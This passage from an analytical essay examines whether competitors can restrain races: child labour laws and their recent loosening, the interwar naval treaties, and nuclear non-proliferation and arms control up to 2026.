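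A more recent paper, Russo and Feigenbaum's *Regulating Child Labor* (2020), found large effects from both child labour laws and compulsory schooling. It used the complete census returns for 1880 and for 1900 to 1930, where earlier researchers had relied on samples. The effects were strongest in the biggest cities, among the children of immigrants, and where parents worked in manufacturing and textiles, which is where we would expect a factory law to matter. Another version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Russo's *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, reports only limited effects on African American children.

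The later dates may explain much of the disagreement. States gradually got better at checking ages, and between 1910 and 1930 states that required birth registration had significantly less under-age employment than those that did not. In *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, Lleras-Muney studied people who were 14 between 1915 and 1939. Those required by law to have one more year of school, for example because the age for a work permit was raised, got about 5% more education.

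Rising incomes and machinery probably caused most of the decline in child labour, though the laws had more effect in cities after about 1910. The case is less impressive as a victory over competition because the gain from employing children was already shrinking for other reasons. Historians have wondered whether powerful employers would have let the laws pass if they had still badly wanted child workers. But most states set limits long before Congress could protect them from competition by neighbouring states, and despite warnings from their own manufacturers, which does not fit a race to the bottom very well.

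### State laws since 2021

States have recently begun to loosen their rules again. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, counts 19 states that weakened child labour protections between 2021 and September 2026, five of them in 2026. It also counts 19 that strengthened theirs, and some states are on both lists. The changes vary in importance, and in five of the 19 states that loosened their laws, the only ones listed concern work with alcohol, such as the age for serving it.

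Other states went further. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring employers to verify a child's age or get a parent's permission. IPM's *States ease child labor laws ahead of summer hiring season* (2026) reports that Washington State raised the limits for teenagers in approved work-based learning programmes from four hours a day to eight, and from 20 hours a week to 48. West Virginia deleted its own list of jobs too dangerous for minors.

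This doesn't look much like the rivalry of 1916. The Economic Policy Institute's list of supporters includes many restaurant, grocery, hotel and home-building associations, whose members mostly compete with nearby businesses. A restaurant in Iowa gains little from undercutting one in Ohio. Employers who want cheaper or more flexible workers will lobby for them whether or not they face competition from another state.

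Federal law also limits how far a state can go. The 1938 Act still applies wherever a state's standard is weaker, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026). The Act sets a general minimum age of 14 and limits hours for those under 16, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. During school terms, 14- and 15-year-olds may work up to three hours a day and 18 hours a week. When Iowa let minors operate powered pizza-dough rollers in 2022, federal law still forbade it. But since the deletion in West Virginia, neither list protects minors there whose jobs the federal Act does not cover.

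The federal minimum is only as good as its enforcement. These figures combine the Department of Labor's own table for 2015 to 2024 with later figures from the Economic Policy Institute and, for the 2025 fines, Legis1, a political news service summarising a congressional research report:

| Fiscal year | Cases with violations | Minors employed illegally | Of these, in hazardous work | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
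| 2015 | 542 | 1,012 | 355 | $1.4 million |
| 2019 | 858 | 3,073 | 544 | $3.2 million |
| 2023 | 955 | 5,792 | 502 | $8.0 million |
| 2024 | 736 | 4,030 | 365 | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | 976 | 5,272 | 773 | $37.2 million |

*Child Labor* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, confirms the general rise since 2015 and notes that most violations involved children working too long or too late. It is hard to know how much of the rise is real, because the count covers only the children whom investigators found and could go up while the true number went down. The Department of Labor itself attributes the increase in its figures up to 2024 to more investigation of child labour.

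The fines for 2025 are also a poor guide to enforcement that year. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* (2026), only 18% of all back pay and penalties assessed in 2025, including those for adult workers, came from violations found that year. One child labour penalty of $1.9 million was for conduct between 2008 and 2013. The department had 611 investigators nationwide in May 2025, the fewest on record.

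Under the compliance condition, the penalty has grown but the chance of detection may be shrinking. Fines averaged about $1,400 per child in 2015 and $7,100 in 2025. If investigators caught one illegal hiring in twenty (another invented figure), the expected fine at the 2025 average would be about $350, which an employer could easily save by keeping a teenager on late shifts for a few months. Legis1 reports that the maximum fine for most violations did not rise with inflation in 2026 because a lapse in government funding had prevented officials from collecting the necessary price data.

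Work permits are a cheap way to improve detection, much as birth certificates were a century ago. The Economic Policy Institute's *New research reveals how work permits reduce child labor violations* reports Fred Bao and Ashish Kabra's findings on federal cases from 2020 to 2025. Children below the legal age were involved in 11.1% of cases in states without a permit requirement and 6.3% in states with one. Hazardous work was about equally common in both. These are shares of the cases that investigators brought, so they do not by themselves show that permits reduce the total number of violations. Even so, it is worrying that Indiana abolished its register of young workers in 2026, although the legislature's analysts had acknowledged that this would make the law harder to enforce.

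A more serious threat to the federal minimum is a proposal in Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, to let states opt out of parts of the 1938 Act. Depending on which parts, that could return states to their position before 1916, when each set its own standards with its neighbours' in mind. Oregon has already prepared for weaker federal rules by writing the federal limits on minors' hours, as they stood in January 2026, into its own law.

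## The naval treaties of 1922–1936

In 1921 the great naval powers were competing to build battleships, which most of their admirals still thought would decide a war at sea. Unlike the American states, which had Congress and the Supreme Court above them, these powers answered to no higher authority. Yet Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and, with few exceptions, to start building no new ones for ten years. The agreement lasted nearly fifteen years, until Japan left it.

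### Why each power wanted to stop

The First World War destroyed the German navy, but the winners kept building warships to compete with one another. In 1916 the American Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. (Both types are called capital ships.) Japan wanted eight of each. According to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982), Britain had 42 capital ships at the start of 1919, the United States 16 and Japan 14. If all three had finished the ships they had authorised, they would have had 43, 35 and 22 in 1923–24, though many of Britain's would have been out of date. By July 1919 President Wilson's adviser Edward House thought relations between Britain and the United States were beginning to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the war.

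Britain could not afford another naval arms race. It had huge war debts, mostly to the United States, and it cut naval spending from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million in 1920–21. The admirals then asked for eight new capital ships, which would cost another £84 million.

Japan could not expect to win a race either. Food riots in 1918 had brought in a government that cared more about social problems than about the fleet. A Japanese naval paper of 28 November 1921, written after the Washington talks had opened, warned that if they failed, a shipbuilding competition "far keener than at present" would follow.

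The United States could probably have won a naval race, but many Americans did not want to pay for one. The navy took 13% of federal spending in 1921. When Senator William Borah called for a disarmament conference, the idea was so popular that President Harding, who had resisted it, adopted it. According to a 2010 article by the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, that they would talk sweetly to the other powers at first and, if that failed, say "God damn you, it's a race!"

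The three governments were therefore in much the same position as the two mill owners in the earlier example, since each preferred shared restraint to an open race. Harding's threat also gave the agreement a penalty, although nobody wrote it into the treaty.

### The Washington Treaty

Hughes opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships that each navy should give up. The United States would lose 30, half of them still under construction. Britain would lose 23 and Japan 25, some of which were planned but not yet begun. Hughes's own admirals had wanted to reach a fixed ratio by building more ships.

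The five powers signed a treaty in February 1922 that followed this plan closely. Its text, which the State Department printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

| | Capital ships kept at first | Limit on capital ships, in tons | Limit on aircraft carriers, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
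| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

This gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Other warships, except carriers, were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The building holiday ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, although Britain could build two new ships and France and Italy could replace a few old ones. A navy had six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns and other fighting equipment, and another twelve months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

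Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60%. It accepted the lower figure in return for a promise that none of the three powers would add to its fortifications or naval bases on most of its Pacific islands. This ruled out major American bases in the Philippines and Guam, and a British one in Hong Kong. Singapore and Pearl Harbor were then the nearest places where Britain or the United States could develop a base, and both were at least 3,000 miles from Japan. A fleet that has sailed so far needs fuel and repairs, so 60% of the American tonnage might be enough for Japan to win near home. In Assadi's terms, the treaty created a defensive advantage by agreement. (The Americans knew how far Japan would bend, because their codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables.)

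### Counting ships and weighing them

The treaty provided no inspectors. Each power told the others when it began and finished a new capital ship or carrier, and gave the ship's dimensions and weight. This worked well enough for battleships because, as Hall points out, nobody could easily hide a warship, build one in a hurry or make one out of a merchant ship. A power that secretly began an extra battleship would need years to finish it, and its rivals would probably have noticed and started their own by then.

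Weight was much harder to check. The treaty measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Suppose a cruiser covers 25,000 square feet of water and its owner has hidden 3,000 tons. A ton of seawater fills about 35 cubic feet, so the ship sits lower by

3,000 × 35 ÷ 25,000 = 4.2 feet

A full load of fuel also makes a ship sit lower in the water, and an observer on the quay cannot see how much fuel is on board. Japan seems to have taken advantage of this. It declared its *Nachi* and *Atago* cruiser classes at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

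Such cheating made individual ships stronger, but it could not produce a secret fleet. Nor did it bring the system down.

### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty set no limit on the number of smaller warships. Britain and France had insisted on this because they had colonies and long trade routes to protect. Competition promptly moved to cruisers. This resembles leakage, except that the activity moved to another weapon instead of another country.

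At the end of the war most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 each of the three main navies began building them at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest that the treaty allowed. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell only about 100, so no navy wanted to be left with the smaller gun. Hall gives the position in 1926:

| | All cruisers, built and building | 10,000-ton cruisers being built | Further 10,000-ton cruisers planned |
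|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 6 | 4 |

The treaty was only partly to blame for the growth in cruiser size. Britain had already laid down a cruiser of 9,750 tons in 1917, and without a limit the growth might have gone further. According to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the political scientist Hedley Bull, who was looking for lessons for nuclear arms control, argued that the limits on big-gun ships also stimulated work on carriers and submarines. The treaty directly encouraged carrier building by letting each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

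Cruisers were also harder to limit than battleships. Two countries can both feel secure if their battle fleets are roughly equal. But a single cruiser can attack merchant ships anywhere on a long route, and the defender needs several cruisers to hunt it down. If each country wants three cruisers for every one the other has, both can be satisfied only if neither has any.

Britain responded that it needed a minimum number of cruisers, whatever other countries built. The Admiralty wanted at least 45 cruisers to protect trade directly. About twelve of these would be refuelling or under repair at any time, which left roughly one for every 2,500 miles of the empire's 80,000 miles of sea routes.

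President Coolidge invited the other powers to Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy refused. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers and limit their size, while the Americans wanted large ones, arguing that a country with few overseas bases needed longer-range ships. An American admiral had already threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by "unlimited wealth". The talks broke down after six weeks. Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, called the ships in dispute "silly little cruisers". By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a race to build them.

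### The London Treaty of 1930

The stock market crash of October 1929 made governments eager to save money again. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, and President Hoover also trusted each other. At London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit every important type of warship. They also extended the holiday for capital ships to the end of 1936 and agreed to dispose of nine more. These are the limits in tons for the smaller ships, with Japan's share worked out from them:

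| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The limits in the table were a compromise. Japan got almost exactly the 70% of American tonnage it wanted overall, but only 60% in heavy cruisers, which both navies valued most. The Americans also agreed to delay finishing their last heavy cruisers, so that Japan would still have about 72% of their heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935.

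France and Italy stayed outside these limits because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. This left Britain bound while two neighbours could build as many cruisers and submarines as they liked. The treaty therefore included an "escalator clause" that allowed the signatories to exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them.

### Japan gives notice

In Tokyo the compromise caused a political crisis. Admiral Kanji Katō, the naval chief of staff, had opposed the 60% ratio from the start. When the navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, accepted it for Japan at the Washington conference, Kanji Katō swore that "war with America starts today!" In 1930 the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi secured approval of the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Over the next few years, Kanji Katō's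 allies drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 and later left the League of Nations. It then asked for a "common upper limit", which would let the Japanese, British and American fleets be the same size. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Treaty. In the ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan said it wanted to end the ratio system and found it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, acknowledged in a press release the same day that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

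Japan's delegates walked out of a second London conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March, and Britain later brought in Germany and the Soviet Union through separate agreements. The treaty limited the size of ships and required the signatories to tell each other what they were building, but it no longer limited how much they built. Hall dismisses these last agreements as forbidding only what their signatories would not or could not have done anyway. Britain formally renounced the remaining treaties in September 1939.

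### Why the system collapsed

Many people at the time, and later historians, blamed Japan's admirals for the collapse of the treaties, with good reason. The argument that had persuaded Tomosaburō Katō in 1921, that Japan would lose an unlimited race against a much richer country, was still sound in 1934. Diplomats and even army generals warned the navy of this. But the officers who accepted the argument had lost power, and after the violence of the early 1930s few politicians dared to oppose the officers who rejected it.

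The ratio gave these officers their cause. Hall calls it a "disastrous mistake", because it offended Japan and isolated the Japanese leaders who supported it, without giving Britain or the United States enough strength to fight in Japanese waters. His account of the damage is persuasive, but it isn't clear what else the negotiators could have done. Britain and the United States would hardly have accepted a Japanese fleet equal to their own, since both had other oceans to guard. Japan also stayed under the ratio for twelve years before giving notice that it would leave the treaty, so resentment alone does not explain the timing.

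The absence of penalties for breaching the treaties mattered less than one might expect, because Japan left legally and on time, and nobody could have made it pay a fine. The real deterrent was still the American threat to build more warships, which had probably become less frightening. Britain and the United States had let their fleets of smaller ships fall well below the treaty limits, while Japan kept close to its own. President Roosevelt began a large building programme in 1933, but Japanese policy had already turned against the treaties.

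Two other changes reduced what the powers stood to lose if the treaty ended. In the 1920s governments believed that cutting spending would restore prosperity, so a treaty that kept fleets small was valuable in itself. By the mid-1930s, as Dingman notes, spending on warships seemed to revive the economy. More seriously, Japan now meant to expand in China. It wanted freedom to act in East Asia more than relief from competition, and a treaty could give it that freedom only if its rivals accepted inferiority there. Together these changes greatly reduced V, the value of future cooperation in the compliance condition.

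The treaty system ended because Japan came under the control of people who no longer wanted its limits. This differs somewhat from the collapse that the argument from competition predicts, in which small breaches lead rivals to cheat in return. Japan built overweight cruisers, but this did not lead Britain and the United States to cheat. The treaties are the best evidence so far that rivals with no government above them can stop an expensive race, at least while they all want to stop. The case is harder to use against the inevitability claim. Governments in 1921 did think battleships decisive, but they limited the ships without giving them up, and battleships took years to build, so any advantage from them would have come slowly.

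### Did the treaties weaken those who kept them?

The treaties certainly saved some money. Britain's eight planned capital ships would have cost £84 million at the Admiralty's price of about £10.5 million each. Britain built two smaller ones instead, so it may have saved more than £60 million, or about £20 million if it would otherwise have built only the four it had already ordered. Nobody can say which figure is right, because the Treasury might have cancelled some of the ships anyway.

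The treaties' effect on tension is harder to judge. Hall observes that the powers reached agreement only when they had no serious quarrels and faced no immediate threat, which suggests that the calm of the 1920s was at least as much a cause of the treaties as a result of them. Relations between Britain and the United States are the best evidence that the treaties reduced tension. Britain had been the strongest naval power for centuries and was about to lose that position to a country it could not outbuild. The treaties let Britain give up its lead gradually and present the change as equality, and the two countries were close allies a few years later.

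Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the American navy in the Second World War, argued that the treaties left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and that the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed one. Goldstein and Maurer also conclude that the treaties kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s.

Hall disagrees, at least about the smaller ships. For most of the period, neither Britain nor the United States had built all the cruisers, destroyers and submarines it was allowed, because their own treasuries, rather than the treaties, had limited construction. Money was probably also the main limit on the island bases. In the mid-1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers and at first paid for only two, so it seems unlikely that it would have spent heavily on Guam without the treaties.

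The holiday did stop Britain and the United States from building capital ships. British firms that made heavy guns and armour plate lost most of their orders, and by the end of the 1920s a single group, Vickers-Armstrong, supplied almost everything. This must have slowed later rearmament. But aircraft and submarines proved able to sink battleships before opposing battleships came within range of each other, so a larger stock of old ones would not have helped much.

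Some historians think the limits even helped the Americans. John Kuehn, whose work Dingman summarises, argues that admirals who could not count on more battleships or forward bases had to rethink how they would cross the Pacific, and developed better carriers and longer-range submarines. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025) says John Jordan's *Warships After Washington* makes a strong case that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five signatories fairly well. After the war, several Japanese writers looked back on the treaty years with regret, arguing that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided war altogether if its politicians had stood up to the admirals.

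Japan gained little from the freedom from treaty limits that its navy had demanded. It built the *Yamato* class, battleships of about 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Dingman thinks they were a waste of money and that the admirals' fixation on one decisive battle led them to overlook the need for better intelligence and defences against submarines.

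## Nuclear weapons: limits on their spread and on arsenals

Since August 1945, when two bombs destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, few people have doubted that nuclear weapons could decide a war, whereas the admirals who expected battleships to decide the next war at sea were largely wrong. Barnett and colleagues therefore call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology.

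Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but far fewer states have them than American leaders feared in the early 1960s, and the world now has about a sixth as many warheads as it had in 1986. The view that efforts to limit the weapons failed is therefore partly right, but it treats these different outcomes as one.

### The first bombs

The United States started its bomb project because it feared that Germany would build one first. Germany's effort was small, and by late 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left when he learned this. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

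In 1946 the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but it would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build a bomb, wanted the American ones destroyed first. Whichever side moved first would have been vulnerable to the other for a while, so neither did. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The evidence favours Barnett and his co-authors on the narrow question of whether rival states could have chosen not to invent the weapon.

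### What Kennedy feared

In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. As president in March 1963, he told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there could be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Five countries had nuclear weapons at the end of 1964. By 1975 there were perhaps seven nuclear powers, if we count Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and India, which had tested a device but not yet made weapons.

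There are nine today. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The table gives the breakdown by country from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes their figures:

| | First test | Warheads in military stockpile | Retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
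| Britain | 1952 | 225 | none |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 80 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | none |
| India | 1974 | 190 | none |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | none |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | none |
| Israel | none confirmed | 90 | none |
| Total | | 9,745 | 2,442 |

Kennedy's numbers were warnings meant to win support for a nuclear test ban, so their failure to come true doesn't prove that the later restraints worked. Perhaps few governments ever wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to pay for them.

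Lists of states that started a nuclear weapons programme or seriously considered one run from about 31 to 38, depending on how much work qualifies. Ten states made their own weapons, including South Africa and the nine that have them today. That leaves between 21 and 28 that considered or pursued weapons without making any, including Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya. Some of these efforts involved little more than a committee and a few physicists, while others, such as Iraq's, employed thousands of people.

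### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The main restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. A party can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

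For many states, agreeing not to build nuclear weapons was a bargain between equals as well as a concession to the great powers. Argentina and Brazil both built secret enrichment plants in the 1970s and 1980s, but each preferred that neither country have the bomb than that both have it. Without being forced by a superpower, they began showing each other their plants, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both countries' facilities.

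Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making these takes large and unusual plants. Each state declares what material it has, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its records using measurements, seals and cameras. They try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, either of which is roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors at first looked mainly at declared sites, which was a serious weakness. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large undeclared programme. A new protocol in 1997 gave inspectors wider access in the states that accepted it.

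Export controls make secret plants harder to build. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on what they would sell and under what conditions.

The United States also reduced its allies' need for nuclear weapons by promising to defend them with its own. This promise is a fairly good substitute, in the sense used earlier, because the protected state avoids most of the expense. It works only while the ally believes it. South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew a division of American troops. The United States warned that going ahead would endanger the whole alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled its order for a French plant that could have extracted plutonium.

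### Do sanctions stop weapons programmes?

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that the main success of sanctions is that the governments with most to fear from them never start a nuclear weapons program. Sanctions seem to have a poor record, he argued, because cases like Pakistan hide this success. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb.

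In a hypothetical example, ten governments consider building a bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue even after the United States imposes sanctions. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find that they failed both times, although the threat of sanctions had stopped eight governments.

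Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. In 1976 and 1977 Congress made the threat much more credible by passing laws that required sanctions for trade in sensitive nuclear technology. As Miller expected, states that depended on the United States then became less likely to start programmes, while isolated states changed less. Miller also compiled a list of American sanctions and found that those imposed since the late 1970s had not halted programmes already under way.

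This is a clever explanation of an awkward record, but a state that depends on the United States often has American protection as well, so it is hard to tell whether the threat of sanctions or the protection kept it from starting a weapons programme. Few states have ever begun a serious programme, so a handful of cases could change the result. Still, it makes sense that the threat of sanctions should work better before a programme starts, because a government that has already paid for the plants and endured the sanctions has less left to lose by finishing.

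### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test but not the programme. By 1989 South Africa had six bombs and was working on a seventh. The bombs were simple devices that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did.

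South Africa's government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including the Cuban troops in Angola. It planned to reveal its nuclear bombs to Western governments in a crisis to frighten them into helping, and never had much intention of using the bombs on an enemy.

That danger went away as Cuba began to withdraw from Angola under an agreement of December 1988 and the Soviet Union lost interest in African wars. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end South Africa's isolation and ordered the bombs dismantled. The country joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the world about the weapons until March 1993. By then, inspectors were already comparing the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium in store. They found no sign that any was missing.

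Critics suspected that de Klerk mainly wanted to keep the bombs from the black majority government that was likely to follow. This may have been part of his motive, but the bombs had also lost their purpose. G had fallen nearly to zero, and the value of good relations with other countries was high. South Africa shows that a state can safely give up the bomb after building it, and that inspectors can verify this afterwards. It is weaker evidence about a state that still thinks it needs the bomb.

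### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times, so there was probably more plutonium than it had declared. In 1993 they demanded to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

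Verification had worked, but the other states could not agree on a penalty they were willing to impose. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. China did not want its neighbour to collapse. So in 1994 the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two civilian reactors in return for freezing its plutonium production.

The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Repeated United Nations sanctions have not stopped its weapons program. SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from 50 warheads to 60 in the year to January 2026.

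North Korea fits the argument from competition fairly well, since its government accepted poverty and isolation to get the bomb. But Kennedy would probably have expected South Korea and Japan to follow within a few years, and neither has. The obvious reason is the American commitment to defend them.

### Iran in 2026

Iran has not left the treaty, and no one has shown that it has built a weapon. Under a 2015 agreement, it kept its enriched uranium within tight limits, which inspectors repeatedly confirmed. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, which takes well over nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a weapon.

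Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026. A memorandum ended the second war in June 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that Iran has pledged not to build a weapon. Negotiations on a permanent settlement then stalled, and on 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

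Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's bombed sites or its stock of 60% enriched uranium since June 2025. Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. The IAEA has noticed regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran keeps enriched uranium, and wants to count the material as soon as possible. Iran also refuses to send the uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In September members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to state broadcaster PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

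The bombing raised the penalty for coming close to building a weapon, but it also lowered the chance of detecting an attempt, because Iran responded by keeping inspectors out. Other governments may have noticed that the United States bombed Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but has not bombed North Korea since that country acquired them. If they conclude that only a bomb can keep them safe, G will rise for them.

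### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit the reduction since the Cold War to a series of treaties between the two countries. These are the most important ones:

| Treaty | In force | Main limit on each side |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–77 | No new launchers for long-range missiles |
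| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers |
| Moscow Treaty | 2003–11 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads |
| New START | 2011–26 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 long-range missiles and bombers |

The 1972 agreement had much the same problem as the Washington Treaty. It froze the number of launchers, so both sides put more warheads on each missile, and the world total of warheads kept rising for fourteen years. Later treaties counted warheads, and inspectors from each country visited the other's bases to check.

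The treaties probably deserve only part of the credit for the cuts. None of them limited warheads in storage. Many short-range weapons were removed after President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev made matching promises in the autumn of 1991, without a treaty or inspections. The Cold War was over by then, so Hall's point about the naval treaties, that powers reach agreement when they have no serious quarrel, applies here too.

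The cuts also did little harm to security, because a country that can destroy an enemy's cities with 200 warheads gains very little from another 20,000. Trump went further in November 2026, telling Fox News that "you only need about ten". The United States has 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, and in the same interview he said deep cuts were hard to make.

### After New START

New START was already weakened before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine but did not withdraw. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up.

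*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months after the treaty ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, neither president had approved such an arrangement when the reports appeared. The 1972 limits on strategic weapons expired in 1977, and the treaty that should have replaced them never came into force, so the Federation is not strictly correct that the end of New START left strategic weapons without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972. But the two governments broadly observed the limits anyway until 1986, which is a useful precedent for a voluntary cap now.

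The United States, Russia and China have not yet agreed to a three-way limit on their nuclear arsenals. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

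In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests a simpler step, in which all three leaders would promise to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. At the last exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it has loaded every launcher. So none of the three countries would have to scrap any missiles or bombers, and they could count each other's by satellite.

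Like the battleship limits, the proposal depends on large objects being hard to hide, and it has the same weakness. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has but not how many warheads are inside a missile, so the United States and Russia could add many warheads without breaking the pledge. Lewis acknowledges this and wants the pledge mainly to buy time for talks.

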